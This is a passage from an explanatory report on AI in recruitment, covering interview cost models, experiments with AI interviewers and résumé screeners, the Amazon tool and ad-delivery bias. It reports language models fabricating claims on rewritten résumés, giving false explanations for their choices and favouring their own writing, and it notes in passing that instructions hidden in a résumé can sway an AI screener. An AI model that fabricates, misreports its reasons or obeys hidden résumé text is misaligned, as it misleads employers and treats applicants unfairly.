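n* = F / (c_H − c_AI)

Here n* is the number of interviews needed to break even, F is a one-off set-up cost of $10,000, c_H is the cost of an interview conducted by a human, and c_AI is the cost of one conducted by the AI. The cost of a human-led interview is the interviewer's time multiplied by the hourly wage, plus overheads such as training and supervision.

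With high wages and a cheap AI, the company saves $6.37 − $1.30 = $5.07 per interview and breaks even after 10,000 / 5.07 = 1,972 interviews. With low wages and a mid-priced AI, it saves only $2.48 − $2.06 = $0.42 per interview and breaks even after 23,810. If the AI costs $3.03 and the human $2.48, the company loses 55 cents on every interview and never breaks even.

| Human cost per interview | AI at $1.30 | AI at $2.06 | AI at $3.03 |
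|---|---|---|---|
| $2.48 (low wages, as in the Philippines) | 8,475 | 23,810 | never |
| $3.50 (middle wages) | 4,545 | 6,944 | 21,277 |
| $6.37 (high wages) | 1,972 | 2,320 | 2,994 |

These costs are stylised estimates, not figures from PSG's accounts. For the AI, Jabarian and Henkel started from a published price of 8 cents a minute, or 77 cents for a typical interview of 9.6 minutes. They multiplied this by 1.69 to get $1.30, and by larger factors to get the two higher prices. A small employer would save little in total. If the hospital interviewed 20 people for its payroll job, even a saving of $5.07 each would come to only $101, against a set-up cost of $10,000.

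The simple formula leaves out failed interviews. If a recruiter has to repeat the 7% in which the system failed and the 5% in which the applicant refused, each AI interview costs about 30 cents more at the low human cost. With the mid-priced AI, the saving per interview falls from 42 cents to 12, and the break-even point rises from 23,810 interviews to about 82,000. Jabarian and Henkel allow only for a 5% failure rate after a year and get a break-even point of 33,333 interviews.

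The formula also assumes that reviewing an interview costs the same whoever conducted it. An interview with a human takes 10 to 20 minutes and costs $2.48 at low wages, so a saving of 42 cents pays for only about two or three minutes of a recruiter's time. The saving disappears if recruiters need more extra time than that to review an interview they didn't conduct.

However, the formula leaves out the additional hires from AI interviews. At the trial's rates, and with one interview per applicant, human interviews at $2.48 each cost about $44 for each person who starts work, and AI interviews at $3.03 each cost about $46. So even where the AI never breaks even under the formula, it comes close if the company counts the cost per hire. In countries with higher wages, the case for the AI is much stronger on either measure.

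### When the AI also rates the applicant

In the Philippines, the AI asked the questions and recruiters evaluated the applicants. The recruitment platform micro1 has a system that does both. It conducts a 30- to 40-minute interview, with a short coding task for technical jobs, then writes a report that rates each skill from "not familiar" to "senior". Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on the platform in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*. Two of the four authors are affiliated with micro1.

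The first experiment tested whether the report helps recruiters choose. It covered 1,108 people who had completed the AI interview for one of four technical jobs. A random half went to recruiters who saw only the résumé and an automated résumé score, and the other half to recruiters who also saw the AI report. Recruiters shortlisted 140 people, and a hiring manager who didn't know about the experiment interviewed the 108 who attended. Counting those who did not attend as failures, 46% of the people shortlisted with the report passed, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it.

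Everyone in this experiment had completed the AI interview, so differences in willingness to do one can't explain the gap. Differences between recruiters might explain part of it, since each recruiter worked with only one of the two groups. Aka and colleagues also measured only whether candidates passed a human interview, not how well they did the job.

The report may have helped partly because it exposed exaggerated résumés. In the second experiment, 21% of those who completed the interview had listed at least one required skill that the AI rated them "not familiar" with. An independent developer who reviewed 60 of the interviews agreed with the AI on 96% of the skills. The report was most useful for junior candidates, whose résumés contain less evidence. Using past data from the platform, Aka and colleagues tested how often a statistical model would rank a candidate who passed the final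 interview above one who failed. Adding the AI ratings raised this rate from 62% to 79% for junior candidates, and from 78% to 86% for the rest.

The second experiment tested the whole process on 34,493 applicants for a junior programming job. The platform invited 25,536 of them to an AI interview and sent the other 8,957 straight to a recruiter. Recruiters picked 35 finalists from each group. In the AI group 19 passed, compared with 12 in the other, a gap of 20 percentage points that could be due to chance because there were so few finalists.

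Only a quarter of the invited applicants completed the interview. Sex made little difference, with men 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points less likely to drop out than women. Résumé quality, education and experience explained hardly any of the drop-out. Aka and colleagues suggest that motivation mattered more. Five months later, 21% of those who had completed the interview and failed it listed a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16% of those who had not completed it. The employer may therefore have gained more motivated candidates, but it may also have lost people who had less time or did not want an AI to assess them.

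Aka and colleagues calculate that the AI interview would cut recruiters' work from about 160 hours to 82. Applicants spent about 4,170 hours on their interviews, or 53 hours for each hour recruiters saved. Roughly 6,400 people took the interview, and 35 reached the final round. In Wiles and Horton's experiment with job advertisements, employers similarly saved time while applicants spent far more.

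### Recorded interviews and who drops out

In an asynchronous interview, the applicant records answers to set questions, and no human or AI responds. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) tested this format in an experiment with 3,296 people who applied for three kinds of technology job in the United States in 2024. The researchers randomly assigned 2,535 applicants to record answers to five questions and 94 to answer the same questions in a live Zoom interview. The other 667 only had to click a link to confirm they were still interested.

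In the last group, 85% clicked the link. Of those invited to Zoom, 68% attended, and of those invited to record their answers, 40% did so. Strong applicants dropped out too. Among those whose résumés scored in the top quarter, 70% completed the live interview and 40% completed the recorded one, although the 70% figure comes from a small group.

The recorded format seems to have deterred applicants more than the AI did. Avery and colleagues told some applicants that an AI would assess their recording and others that the hiring team would. The two groups' completion rates differed by 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Asking for video instead of audio lowered completion by 6 points. In a separate survey experiment with 606 people in similar occupations, those who imagined being invited to a recorded interview thought the employer had invited more candidates, and rated the process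 as less fair, than those who imagined a live one.

This helps explain why so few people refused the AI in the Philippines. The 5% who refused includes only people who had already begun a conversation with it. The interview was also short, the agent responded to what people said, and the alternative was an interview with a human. On micro1, the AI interview was an extra half-hour task, and the comparison group had no interview at that stage. The 75% drop-out may therefore reflect the length of the task as much as any dislike of AI.

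Women's completion rate for the recorded interviews was 5.1 percentage points lower than men's, although women and men were equally likely to confirm their interest when there was no interview. Avery and colleagues found no similar pattern by race. They invited only 94 people to Zoom interviews, too few to test whether live interviews have the same effect on women.

Professional recruiters and the interview platform's AI tool both scored the 1,019 completed interviews. On average, the tool scored women higher than men, while the recruiters scored men slightly higher. The tool, which is not generative, uses an older language model to analyse transcripts and a scoring model trained on more than 125,000 expert-rated interviews.

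Men made up 59% of the people who completed an interview, 63% of the top quarter by the recruiters' scores and 48% of the top quarter by the AI's. The impact ratio was about 0.85 for the recruiters' scores (women's selection rate divided by men's) and about 0.64 for the AI's (men's divided by women's). Selection rates were therefore less equal under the AI's scores, with women selected at the higher rate. This could mean that the AI favoured women or that the women who completed the interview gave better answers, and selection rates alone can't show which.

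To find out whether the AI's or the recruiters' scores were more accurate, Avery and colleagues looked up the applicants on LinkedIn a year later. An applicant whose AI score was one standard deviation higher was 7.2 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' scores. Even the AI scores explained only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job.

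Getting a job also doesn't show that someone is good at it. More than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used this interview platform at the time, so the same tool may have scored some applicants again when they applied elsewhere. A high score would then predict a new job partly because other employers were using the same scoring tool.

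## Screening applications when applicants also use AI

An employer usually decides whom to interview from a résumé and perhaps a cover letter. A language model can read both in seconds, and applicants can use the same kind of model to write them. Fast screening is useful only if the model selects the better applicants and the documents still contain enough information to tell applicants apart.

### How a language model screens a résumé

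To screen the 300 applications for its payroll job, the hospital's software first converts each résumé into plain text. A language model then extracts facts, such as four years in payroll and a bookkeeping certificate, compares them with the job description and returns a judgment.

An employer that screens résumés with AI chooses what form the AI's judgment takes. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, compared six forms: a yes or no, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés and a ranking of four. They generated 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, adding or removing qualifications, and gave them to four models that anyone can download.

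Scores reflected changes in qualifications better than yes-or-no answers did. For a software job, the model MiniMax-M3 gave an average score of 72 to a résumé that met every requirement and 59.5 to a version that lacked three of them. When asked for a yes or no, it shortlisted both versions every time. But an employer using scores has to set a pass mark, and may need a new one after switching models, because the mark that best matched each model's own yes-or-no answers ranged from 53 to 73.

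A checklist is easier for a recruiter to verify, but it can also be wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87% of the required qualifications missing from résumés, while MiniMax-M3 detected only 26%. When comparing two résumés, all four models picked the stronger one more often when it came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. An employer can run each comparison in both orders and send inconsistent results to a recruiter. Instructions that an applicant hides in a résumé can also influence an AI screener.

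### Does the model pick the better applicant?

A model might screen 300 résumés in a few minutes, but the employer also needs the screening to be valid, meaning that it favors the applicants who would do the job better. Validity is hard to test because nobody knows for certain which of two real applicants that would be.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, avoided this problem by constructing pairs of résumés for which the correct answer was known. They collected 186 real job descriptions and used language models to write résumés that met exactly the stated requirements. They then made better versions by adding preferred qualifications and worse versions by removing required ones. A valid screener should always choose the better version and decline to choose between résumés with the same qualifications.

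The table gives the share of pairs in which each model chose the better résumé:

| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 97% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 93% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66% | 84% | 91% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 74% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 66% | 76% |

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the résumés behind these figures. On résumés that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote, every model did as well or better.

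The first column is probably the most relevant to a popular vacancy, where many applicants near the cut-off differ only slightly. Some figures are no better than chance because the models could decline to choose, which counted as an error and made up most of their errors. When GPT-5 failed to choose the better résumé, it declined in 90% of cases and picked the worse one in 10%. Declining does little harm if a recruiter then reads both résumés. But many screening systems have to produce a ranking, so the model can't decline.

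The models differed even more on pairs with equal qualifications. For software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly declined to choose in 99% of these pairs and GPT-5 in 98%, but Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 18%. When models did choose, their explanations were sometimes false, such as citing better formatting when the two résumés looked alike. The paired résumés also differed in signals of sex or race, so some of these choices may have been discriminatory.

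On real, anonymised résumés from a Reddit forum, the models' share of correct choices was nine percentage points lower on average. GPT-5's share fell from 94% to 87%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 72% to 43%.

In this test, the better candidate is the one with more of the qualifications in the job description, whether or not they matter for the work. If the hospital asks for a degree that a payroll clerk doesn't need, a model that always prefers graduates gets full marks. Passing the test is therefore a minimum requirement. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. However, the newer models that Roy and colleagues tested still missed many gaps in qualifications.

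A résumé's wording can also change the screening result when its facts stay the same. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, wrote résumés for 102 invented candidates and changed only the presentation. They added padding, turned bullet points into paragraphs, polished the prose with AI or jumbled the text as software does when it misreads a file. Across six small open models, these changes altered the results of 29% to 46% of comparisons between two candidates. Llama 3.1 8B, which was best at recognising stronger candidates, changed its result in 30% of comparisons. These figures include ties that became narrow preferences, so not every change was a full reversal. Larger commercial models may be more stable.

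### Why agreement with recruiters is not enough

Researchers often test a screener by comparing its choices with recruiters' ratings or with the people an employer hired. Castleman and colleagues object that recruiters also make invalid and biased decisions. Suppose the hospital's recruiters pick the better of two applicants 60% of the time, and a model agrees with them 90% of the time. The model could be right between 50% and 70% of the time, depending on how often it is right when they disagree. High agreement therefore shows that the model can cheaply replace the recruiters' judgment, but not that their judgment was sound.

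Past hires are also a poor standard, because the hospital knows how the clerks it hired turned out but never saw the rejected applicants at work. If its recruiters always turned down people with career breaks, its records can't show whether those people would have been good clerks. Zhao and Wei add that recruitment records reflect exposure and preference as well as qualification. An applicant whom no recruiter contacted may have been unqualified, or may have appeared too far down the search results to be noticed.

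A more convincing test would be to score applicants, hide the scores from the recruiters and check a year later whether the clerks with higher scores made fewer payroll errors. The hospital would also have to hire some people with low scores for comparison. The experiments described above used documents and did not track anyone's performance in a job, so they can't show whether language models select better workers.

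### Claims that AI adds to a résumé

AI may have added invented details to a résumé before a screener sees it. *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (Takano, 2026) tested an automated workflow that rewrites a résumé to suit a job description, then uses the new version to prepare interview questions and feedback on the answers. Applicants use tools like this, as do recruiters who advise candidates. The workflow does not score anyone, but it can base an interview question on an invented certificate in the rewritten résumé.

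Takano ran ten invented résumés through the workflow, each with two job descriptions and three repetitions, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. One set of runs had no safeguard, another included a strict instruction not to add facts, and a third had a person correct the rewritten résumé.

| Safeguard | Résumés with an unsupported or distorted claim | Such claims per résumé |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 6.8 |
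| Instruction not to add facts | 50% | 0.9 |
| Correction by a person | 75% | 2.8 |

The reviewer removed every invented name and contact detail but missed nearly half of the plausible new claims. Takano did not test combining the instruction with the human correction, though that would probably work better.

Almost every job description also contained a requirement that the candidate did not meet. Without a safeguard, 47% of the rewritten résumés falsely claimed that the candidate met it. This is the most serious finding for screening, because a model that compares résumés with the job description will favor these false claims. The instruction lowered the share to 5% and human correction to 2%.

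The 97% figure needs some caution because it includes small distortions, such as dropping the word "basic" before a skill. The sample was also small, and Takano was the only reviewer. Another language model counted the errors, and in a check its results matched the final human verdict on 18 of 20 résumés. However, the newer Claude Fable 5 also added or distorted claims in 18 of 20 résumés in a smaller run without safeguards.

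### What employers lose when tailored letters become cheap

Employers also have more applications to read. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) reports that the average coding job on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short remote jobs, attracted 29 applications before the release of ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) cites a 2025 LinkedIn report that applications had risen 45% within a year. Neither figure proves that AI caused the increase, but a tool that writes an application in seconds makes it easier to send more.

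A tailored cover letter used to give employers some information simply because it took work. Galdin and Silbert build on a 1973 model by the economist Michael Spence, in which a signal is informative if good candidates can produce it more cheaply than weak ones. In the simplest case, the condition is:

cost to a strong candidate < benefit of a tailored letter < cost to a weak candidate

Suppose a hospital is hiring a payroll clerk, and a tailored letter improves an applicant's chances enough to justify an hour's work. An experienced payroll clerk can write one in 20 minutes. Someone who first has to find out what the job involves needs two hours, so only the experienced clerk writes one. If a language model lets both write the letter in one minute, both will send one, and the hospital can't use the letters to tell them apart.

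Galdin and Silbert tested this argument on 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to rate how well each letter fitted the job post, from 0 to 18. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored letters. Among hired workers, those with more tailored letters were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers seemed to know this, because a letter that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by $26, on jobs that paid $30 to $250.

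By the spring and summer of 2024, the same improvement was worth only $15, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job successfully. Letters from the platform's AI tool averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for letters before ChatGPT. Among users of the tool, those who spent longer on an application submitted less tailored letters. Time spent on the application still predicted good work, but employers could no longer infer that time from the letter.

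Galdin and Silbert simulated how hiring before ChatGPT would have changed if cover letters had carried no information. The most able fifth of workers would have been hired 19% less often, and the least able fifth 14% more often. These widely quoted figures are simulated and probably overstate the change so far, because employers still gave tailored letters some weight in 2024.

Cui and colleagues studied the same platform after it introduced its AI tool in April 2023. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. Employers relied more on workers' records, and the correlation between replies and the platform's reputation score rose by 22%. The researchers found no evidence of a change in overall hiring, job completion or wages. However, their data end after five months, and who gets the jobs could have changed even if these overall measures did not. Still,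 if employers had started hiring much weaker workers, completion rates should have fallen.

The tool improved letters most for workers who had previously written less tailored ones, so it may help capable people who write poorly. But newcomers have no reputation score, so they are at a disadvantage when employers rely more on past work.

A theoretical paper by Qian and Yu (2026), *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, reaches a similar conclusion about the best hiring rule. Employers should rely more on qualifications and work history as applicants with similar records differ more in how well they can embellish the rest of their application. Qian and Yu also propose a second route that would admit some applicants with weaker records based on what they report about themselves.

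Applicants' use of AI probably hurts the hospital less than it hurts an employer on Freelancer.com. Before ChatGPT, the average freelancer spent about a minute and a half on an application, and the employer often had little else to judge by. The hospital can interview applicants and give them a sample payroll to check, so it can find out who knows the work even if all 300 letters are excellent.

### When a model screens its own writing

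If employers and applicants both use AI, an applicant's choice of writing tool can affect the screening result. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés written before language models became widespread and had several models write new summary paragraphs for them. Each model then chose between its own summary and the original, without seeing the rest of the résumé.

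After adjusting for measurable differences in writing quality, Xu and colleagues found that the larger models were 67 to 82 percentage points more likely to choose their own summary than the human-written one. For GPT-4o, the difference was 82 points, which means it chose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human-written one about 9%. The three models compared with human raters tended to choose their own summaries even when the raters preferred the human-written ones.

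Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each round, a model chose four of ten résumés, two from each of five candidates, one with a human-written summary and one with an AI-written summary. The AI versions were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. But each candidate's two résumés listed identical qualifications, so the model had little except the writing to distinguish them. In a real applicant pool, differences in experience would often outweigh the writing.

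When models compared their own summaries with another model's, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's. Some apparent self-preference may therefore be a preference for a style that many models share.

A larger study suggests a smaller effect when all applicants use AI. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 models write cover letters for 500 candidates, and nine of those models scored them from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw only the letter, the most favoured writing model gained 0.45 points on average. When they also saw the CV, the largest average advantage fell to 0.12 points. In that setting, DeepSeek V4 Flash showed the strongest preference for its own letters, at 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost none. For comparison, strong candidates scored 2.25 points higher than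 moderate ones on their CVs alone.

Even small differences matter near a cut-off. Pagan and colleagues gave strong candidates letters from one model and weaker candidates letters from another. In the worst combination, about 1.8 of 25 strong candidates lost their places because of the writing model. The evaluators consistently scored letters from two small models that people can run free on a laptop lower, so applicants who can't pay for a better tool may be at a disadvantage.

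Xu and colleagues tested two remedies. One was an instruction to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the résumé. The other was a majority vote between the main model and two small models with little self-preference. The table shows the remaining bias against human-written summaries, in percentage points:

| Main model | No remedy | Instruction | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
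| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The vote reduces the bias more, but two weak models can outvote a strong one. In Chen and Xiao's tests, one of those small models, Llama 3.2 3B, gave the better candidate the higher score in only 55% of pairs. An employer that uses a vote should check that the panel still identifies good applicants.

Giving the model the full CV is a simpler precaution, but it does not work for every model. In Pagan and colleagues' study, adding the CV made DeepSeek V3.2 more sensitive to the choice of writing tool. An employer could also leave cover letters and summary paragraphs out of the score. The model would then score applicants on their listed experience and qualifications, which a recruiter can check.

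## How Amazon's recruiting model learned to mark down women

Hiring software disadvantaged some applicants before employers used language models to read cover letters. The best-known case is a recruiting tool that Amazon started building in 2014, which learned from the company's own records. Nearly everything the public knows about it comes from Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), a Reuters investigation that relies on five unnamed people familiar with the project.

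### What Reuters reported

Amazon wanted software that could search the web for promising candidates and rate them from one to five stars. One source said the company wanted to put in 100 résumés and get back the five people to hire. A team of about a dozen people in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location. Each model learned to recognise about 50,000 terms from résumés that past candidates, mostly men, had submitted over ten years.

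By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool rated men and women differently for software developer and other technical jobs. It marked down résumés that included the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants share, such as programming, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

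Engineers made the models neutral to the terms they had found, but could not rule out that the models would discriminate in other ways. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and its results were close to random. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017, after executives lost hope in the project.

### What rests on unnamed sources

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates | Amazon's statement |
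| Recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone | Unnamed sources; Amazon did not dispute that recruiters looked |
| It marked down "women's" and two women's colleges | Unnamed sources |
| It favoured "executed" and "captured" | One unnamed source |
| It recommended unqualified people, almost at random | Unnamed sources |

Amazon declined to comment on the tool in the first version of the story, which survives in Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), and its statement appeared in a later update. The statement and the sources can both be right if recruiters looked at the recommendations and then judged the candidates themselves. Dastin does not say how large the penalty was or how many women it affected.

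Some retellings go further than this evidence. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon axes AI recruiting tool that wasn’t too keen on women* (2018) reports that Amazon had used AI to review résumés since 2014, but the team only began building the tool that year. The headline of Meyer's *Amazon Reportedly Killed an AI Recruitment System* (2018) attributes the project's end to discrimination alone, although the article also mentions the random recommendations. Recruiter's trade report *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018) says that the project never got beyond a trial phase and that Amazon dropped it for many reasons, including the tool's failure to find strong candidates.

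*Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021), a study of gender cues in résumés, also retells the story, stating that the model learned from hiring data that men were more likely to be hired. Dastin reports only that the models learned from patterns in submitted résumés, not what outcome they predicted, and the explanation for the bias depends on that outcome.

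Amazon continued to automate some of its screening. It has described using machine learning to advance some applicants for certain roles before a recruiter reads their résumés, while recruiters review everyone else. In a later account, Amazon reports that candidates who reach the interview stage through its matching technology are 24% more likely to get a positive outcome from their first round of interviews. The company says it tests its tools for fairness, but neither account gives results for men and women.

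### Learning from biased hiring records

If Amazon's models did learn from past hiring decisions, they would have reproduced any bias in those decisions. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, calls this "laundering" human bias through software.

The following example is illustrative, with invented figures. Over several years, 1,000 equally qualified people applied for IT jobs at a hospital, which hired men at a higher rate than women:

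| | Applicants | Hired | Hiring rate | Odds of being hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 800 | 200 | 25% | 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.333 |
| Women | 200 | 30 | 15% | 0.15 / 0.85 = 0.176 |

Suppose the word "women's" appears on every woman's résumé and on no man's. A logistic model, a standard tool for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, estimates the probability p that the hospital hires an applicant:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × w

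Here w is 1 if the résumé contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. The men's odds give a = ln(0.333) = −1.10. The weight of the word is the difference between the two groups:

b = ln(0.176 / 0.333) = −0.64

A weight of −0.64 on the word cuts the odds of selection by nearly half, to about 0.53 times what they were, although the word has nothing to do with ability. If each year of experience added 0.16 to the score, a woman would need four more years than a man to get the same score.

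Ranking can make the bias worse than it was in the records. The hospital gave 30 of its 230 jobs, or 13%, to women. If it used this model to pick the 230 highest-scoring applicants, it would pick only men, because every man scores higher than every woman.

### Why deleting the word leaves proxies

The hospital's engineers could delete "women's" from every résumé and train the model again. But suppose that 40% of the women and 5% of the men used the word "volunteered", and that recruiters paid no attention to it. The hospital hired 12 of the 80 women and 10 of the 40 men who used the word. That is 18% of the applicants who used it, compared with 24% of the rest.

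While "women's" is in the data, "volunteered" has a weight of zero. When "women's" is removed, the weight of "volunteered" becomes −0.32, because the model now uses it as a proxy for being a woman. The model also marks down the 40 men who used the word. With more proxies of this kind, the model can identify women's résumés more reliably, and the combined penalty approaches the original −0.64.

Real résumés contain many such clues. Parasurama and Sedoc studied 709,000 résumés from eight American IT firms and matched 174,000 men with 174,000 women who had similar experience, degrees and skills. They trained models to predict sex from the text. Given one résumé from a man and one from a woman, a simple model based on word counts correctly identified which was which 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After the researchers removed names, gendered words such as "waitress", and hobbies,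 its accuracy fell to 75%. BigBird, an early language model that also uses context and style, reached 82% on the same edited résumés.

The words that most strongly indicated a woman included "Wellesley", the name of a women's college, and "greeted". Those that indicated a man included "scout" and "forklift". Neither "executed" nor "captured" was among the top 20 verbs for men. Amazon's applicants may have written differently, but the claim about those two verbs comes from one person.

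Deleting the 10,000 most revealing terms lowered BigBird's success rate only to 72%. Parasurama and Sedoc did not retrain it after the deletions, and a newly trained model could probably find more clues in the remaining text. Removing more text made a separate screening model worse at predicting which applicants got a callback. This drop in accuracy is hard to interpret because the callbacks may have been biased.

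### Is a male majority enough?

A model that compares hired applicants with rejected ones learns from the difference in hiring rates. If the hospital in the example had hired 25% of each group, it would have taken on 200 men and 50 women. Men would make up 80% of the hires, but the odds of being hired would be 0.333 for both groups, and the weight of "women's" would be ln(1) = 0. A male majority alone therefore does not make the model prefer men in this example, although the usual explanation of the Amazon case, which Dastin also gives, is that the model preferred men because most of the résumés came from men.

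The result changes if the model learns what past hires look like compared with people in general. Suppose it compares those 250 hires, 20% of whom are women, with a sample of online profiles, half of which belong to women. The weight is then:

b = ln[(0.20 / 0.80) / (0.50 / 0.50)] = ln(0.25) = −1.39

This penalty is more than twice as large as the one from biased hiring, even though the hospital treated its applicants equally. If the comparison group were the hospital's own applicants, 20% of whom are women, the weight would be zero again.

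Amazon may have done something like this, since it wanted to find candidates on the web and Dastin mentions no comparison with rejected applicants. The published evidence doesn't show whether the bias came from unequal hiring rates, this kind of comparison, or both.

Having few women in the data also makes a model's estimates less reliable. If ten résumés contain a term and the employer hires 25% of applicants whether or not they use it, there is about a 6% chance that it hired none of the ten. The model could then lower a résumé's score for an irrelevant term, or raise it if the employer happened to hire unusually many of the ten. With 500 models and 50,000 terms in each, such errors may help explain why Amazon's results were close to random.

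### Job advertisements that fewer women saw

Recruitment technology can also disadvantage women before anyone applies. An employer that advertises on Facebook chooses a target audience, but an algorithm selects who in that audience sees the advertisement, partly by predicting who will respond. If mostly men have clicked on similar advertisements, the algorithm may show the next one mostly to men.

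Global Witness, a campaign organisation, placed real job advertisements on Facebook in Britain without targeting either sex. Men made up 96% of the people shown the one for mechanics and 75% of those shown the one for pilots. Women made up 95% of those shown the one for nursery nurses. Ekklesia, a British news and comment site, reported that 97% of the people shown an advertisement for a receptionist in the Netherlands were women.

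Withholding gender from the algorithm may not prevent this. ProPublica reports that, after a settlement with civil rights groups, Facebook introduced a portal for job advertisements that kept its algorithm from considering gender or age when finding an audience. Men still made up 87% of the more than 20,000 people who saw a driver advertisement from Dolese Bros., which had no gender preference.

These figures could have an innocent explanation, since more men than women may be qualified to drive trucks or repair cars. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed a test that rules this out. They ran pairs of advertisements at the same time for jobs with similar requirements but different gender balances. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men, and at Instacart, where more than half were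 women. If only qualifications mattered, the two advertisements should have reached about the same share of women.

The other pairs were for software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and for sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller. Imana and colleagues used North Carolina voter records to build audiences with roughly equal numbers of men and women, and showed each pair of ads to three of these audiences. On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a statistically significant difference that matched the existing workforces. On LinkedIn, only one comparison showed a significant difference, which was just above the threshold and in the opposite direction. The LinkedIn result is less certain because the researchers had to infer viewers' sex from their county, and LinkedIn hid the county for about a third or more of viewers.

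An employer's choice of settings explained only part of the gap. In the first tests, Imana and colleagues asked Facebook to find people likely to act on the advertisement. When they asked it to reach as many people as possible instead, the differences shrank, but seven of the nine were still significant.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found in February 2025 that the way Facebook delivered job ads indirectly discriminated by sex. Facebook's owner, Meta, acknowledged that the algorithm could use gender data and failed to rebut the presumption of discrimination, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. The Institute held that Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm, as Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. France's rights watchdog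 reached a similar conclusion in October 2025, but Meta rejected it, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

### What carries over to language models

A language model doesn't learn from one employer's records, so nobody can calculate its bias from hiring rates as in the hospital example. It may absorb a stereotype from general text. Developers then train it further by rewarding some kinds of answer and discouraging others, which may weaken the stereotype, leave it in place or overcorrect it. The direction of the bias can also differ between tasks. The chatbots that Born and colleagues tested recommended lower salaries for women, while the interview-scoring tool in Avery and colleagues' experiment, which used an older language model, rated women higher than men. Only direct tests can show which sex, if either, a current model favors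 when it screens résumés.

The problem of proxies does carry over. BigBird identified women's résumés better than the word-count model did, and today's much larger models can probably detect subtler clues, so deleting names is unlikely to prevent them from inferring an applicant's sex. Removing stereotypes that a model learned from general text doesn't solve this either. When Parasurama and Sedoc used word representations that other researchers had edited to remove such stereotypes, the success rate in predicting sex fell only from 68% to 67%.

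An employer can also recreate Amazon's problem by training a language model further on its own hiring decisions, or by asking it to find people who resemble its current staff. The bias would be harder to find than in a logistic model, where an engineer can look up the weight of "women's". A language model has no single weight for a word, so the employer can find the bias only through repeated tests.

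## Gender and racial bias in résumé screening by language models

A paired-résumé test checks a language model for bias by asking it to judge two versions of the same résumé that differ only in the applicant's name. The names suggest different sexes or races, so any consistent difference in the answers must come from the names. In one large test of 14 models, a model from 2023 favoured men and applicants with distinctively White names, while most later models slightly favoured women and applicants with distinctively Black names. Other tests have found larger gaps, no gaps, or a preference for men, depending on the model and the question asked.

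### The human baseline

Economists developed the test to study human employers. In an experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with distinctively White names, such as Emily and Greg, received 50% more callbacks than equivalent résumés with distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha and Jamal, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024).

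Kline, Rose and Walters repeated the test on a much larger scale in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent more than 83,000 invented applications to 108 of the largest American companies, for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each. Every job received four pairs of applications, with a Black name and a White name in each pair. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, a callback gap equal to about 9% of the average rate for Black applicants.

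Companies contacted men and women equally often on average, but some favoured men and others favoured women. Racial discrimination also varied between companies. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination.

### The same test on 14 language models

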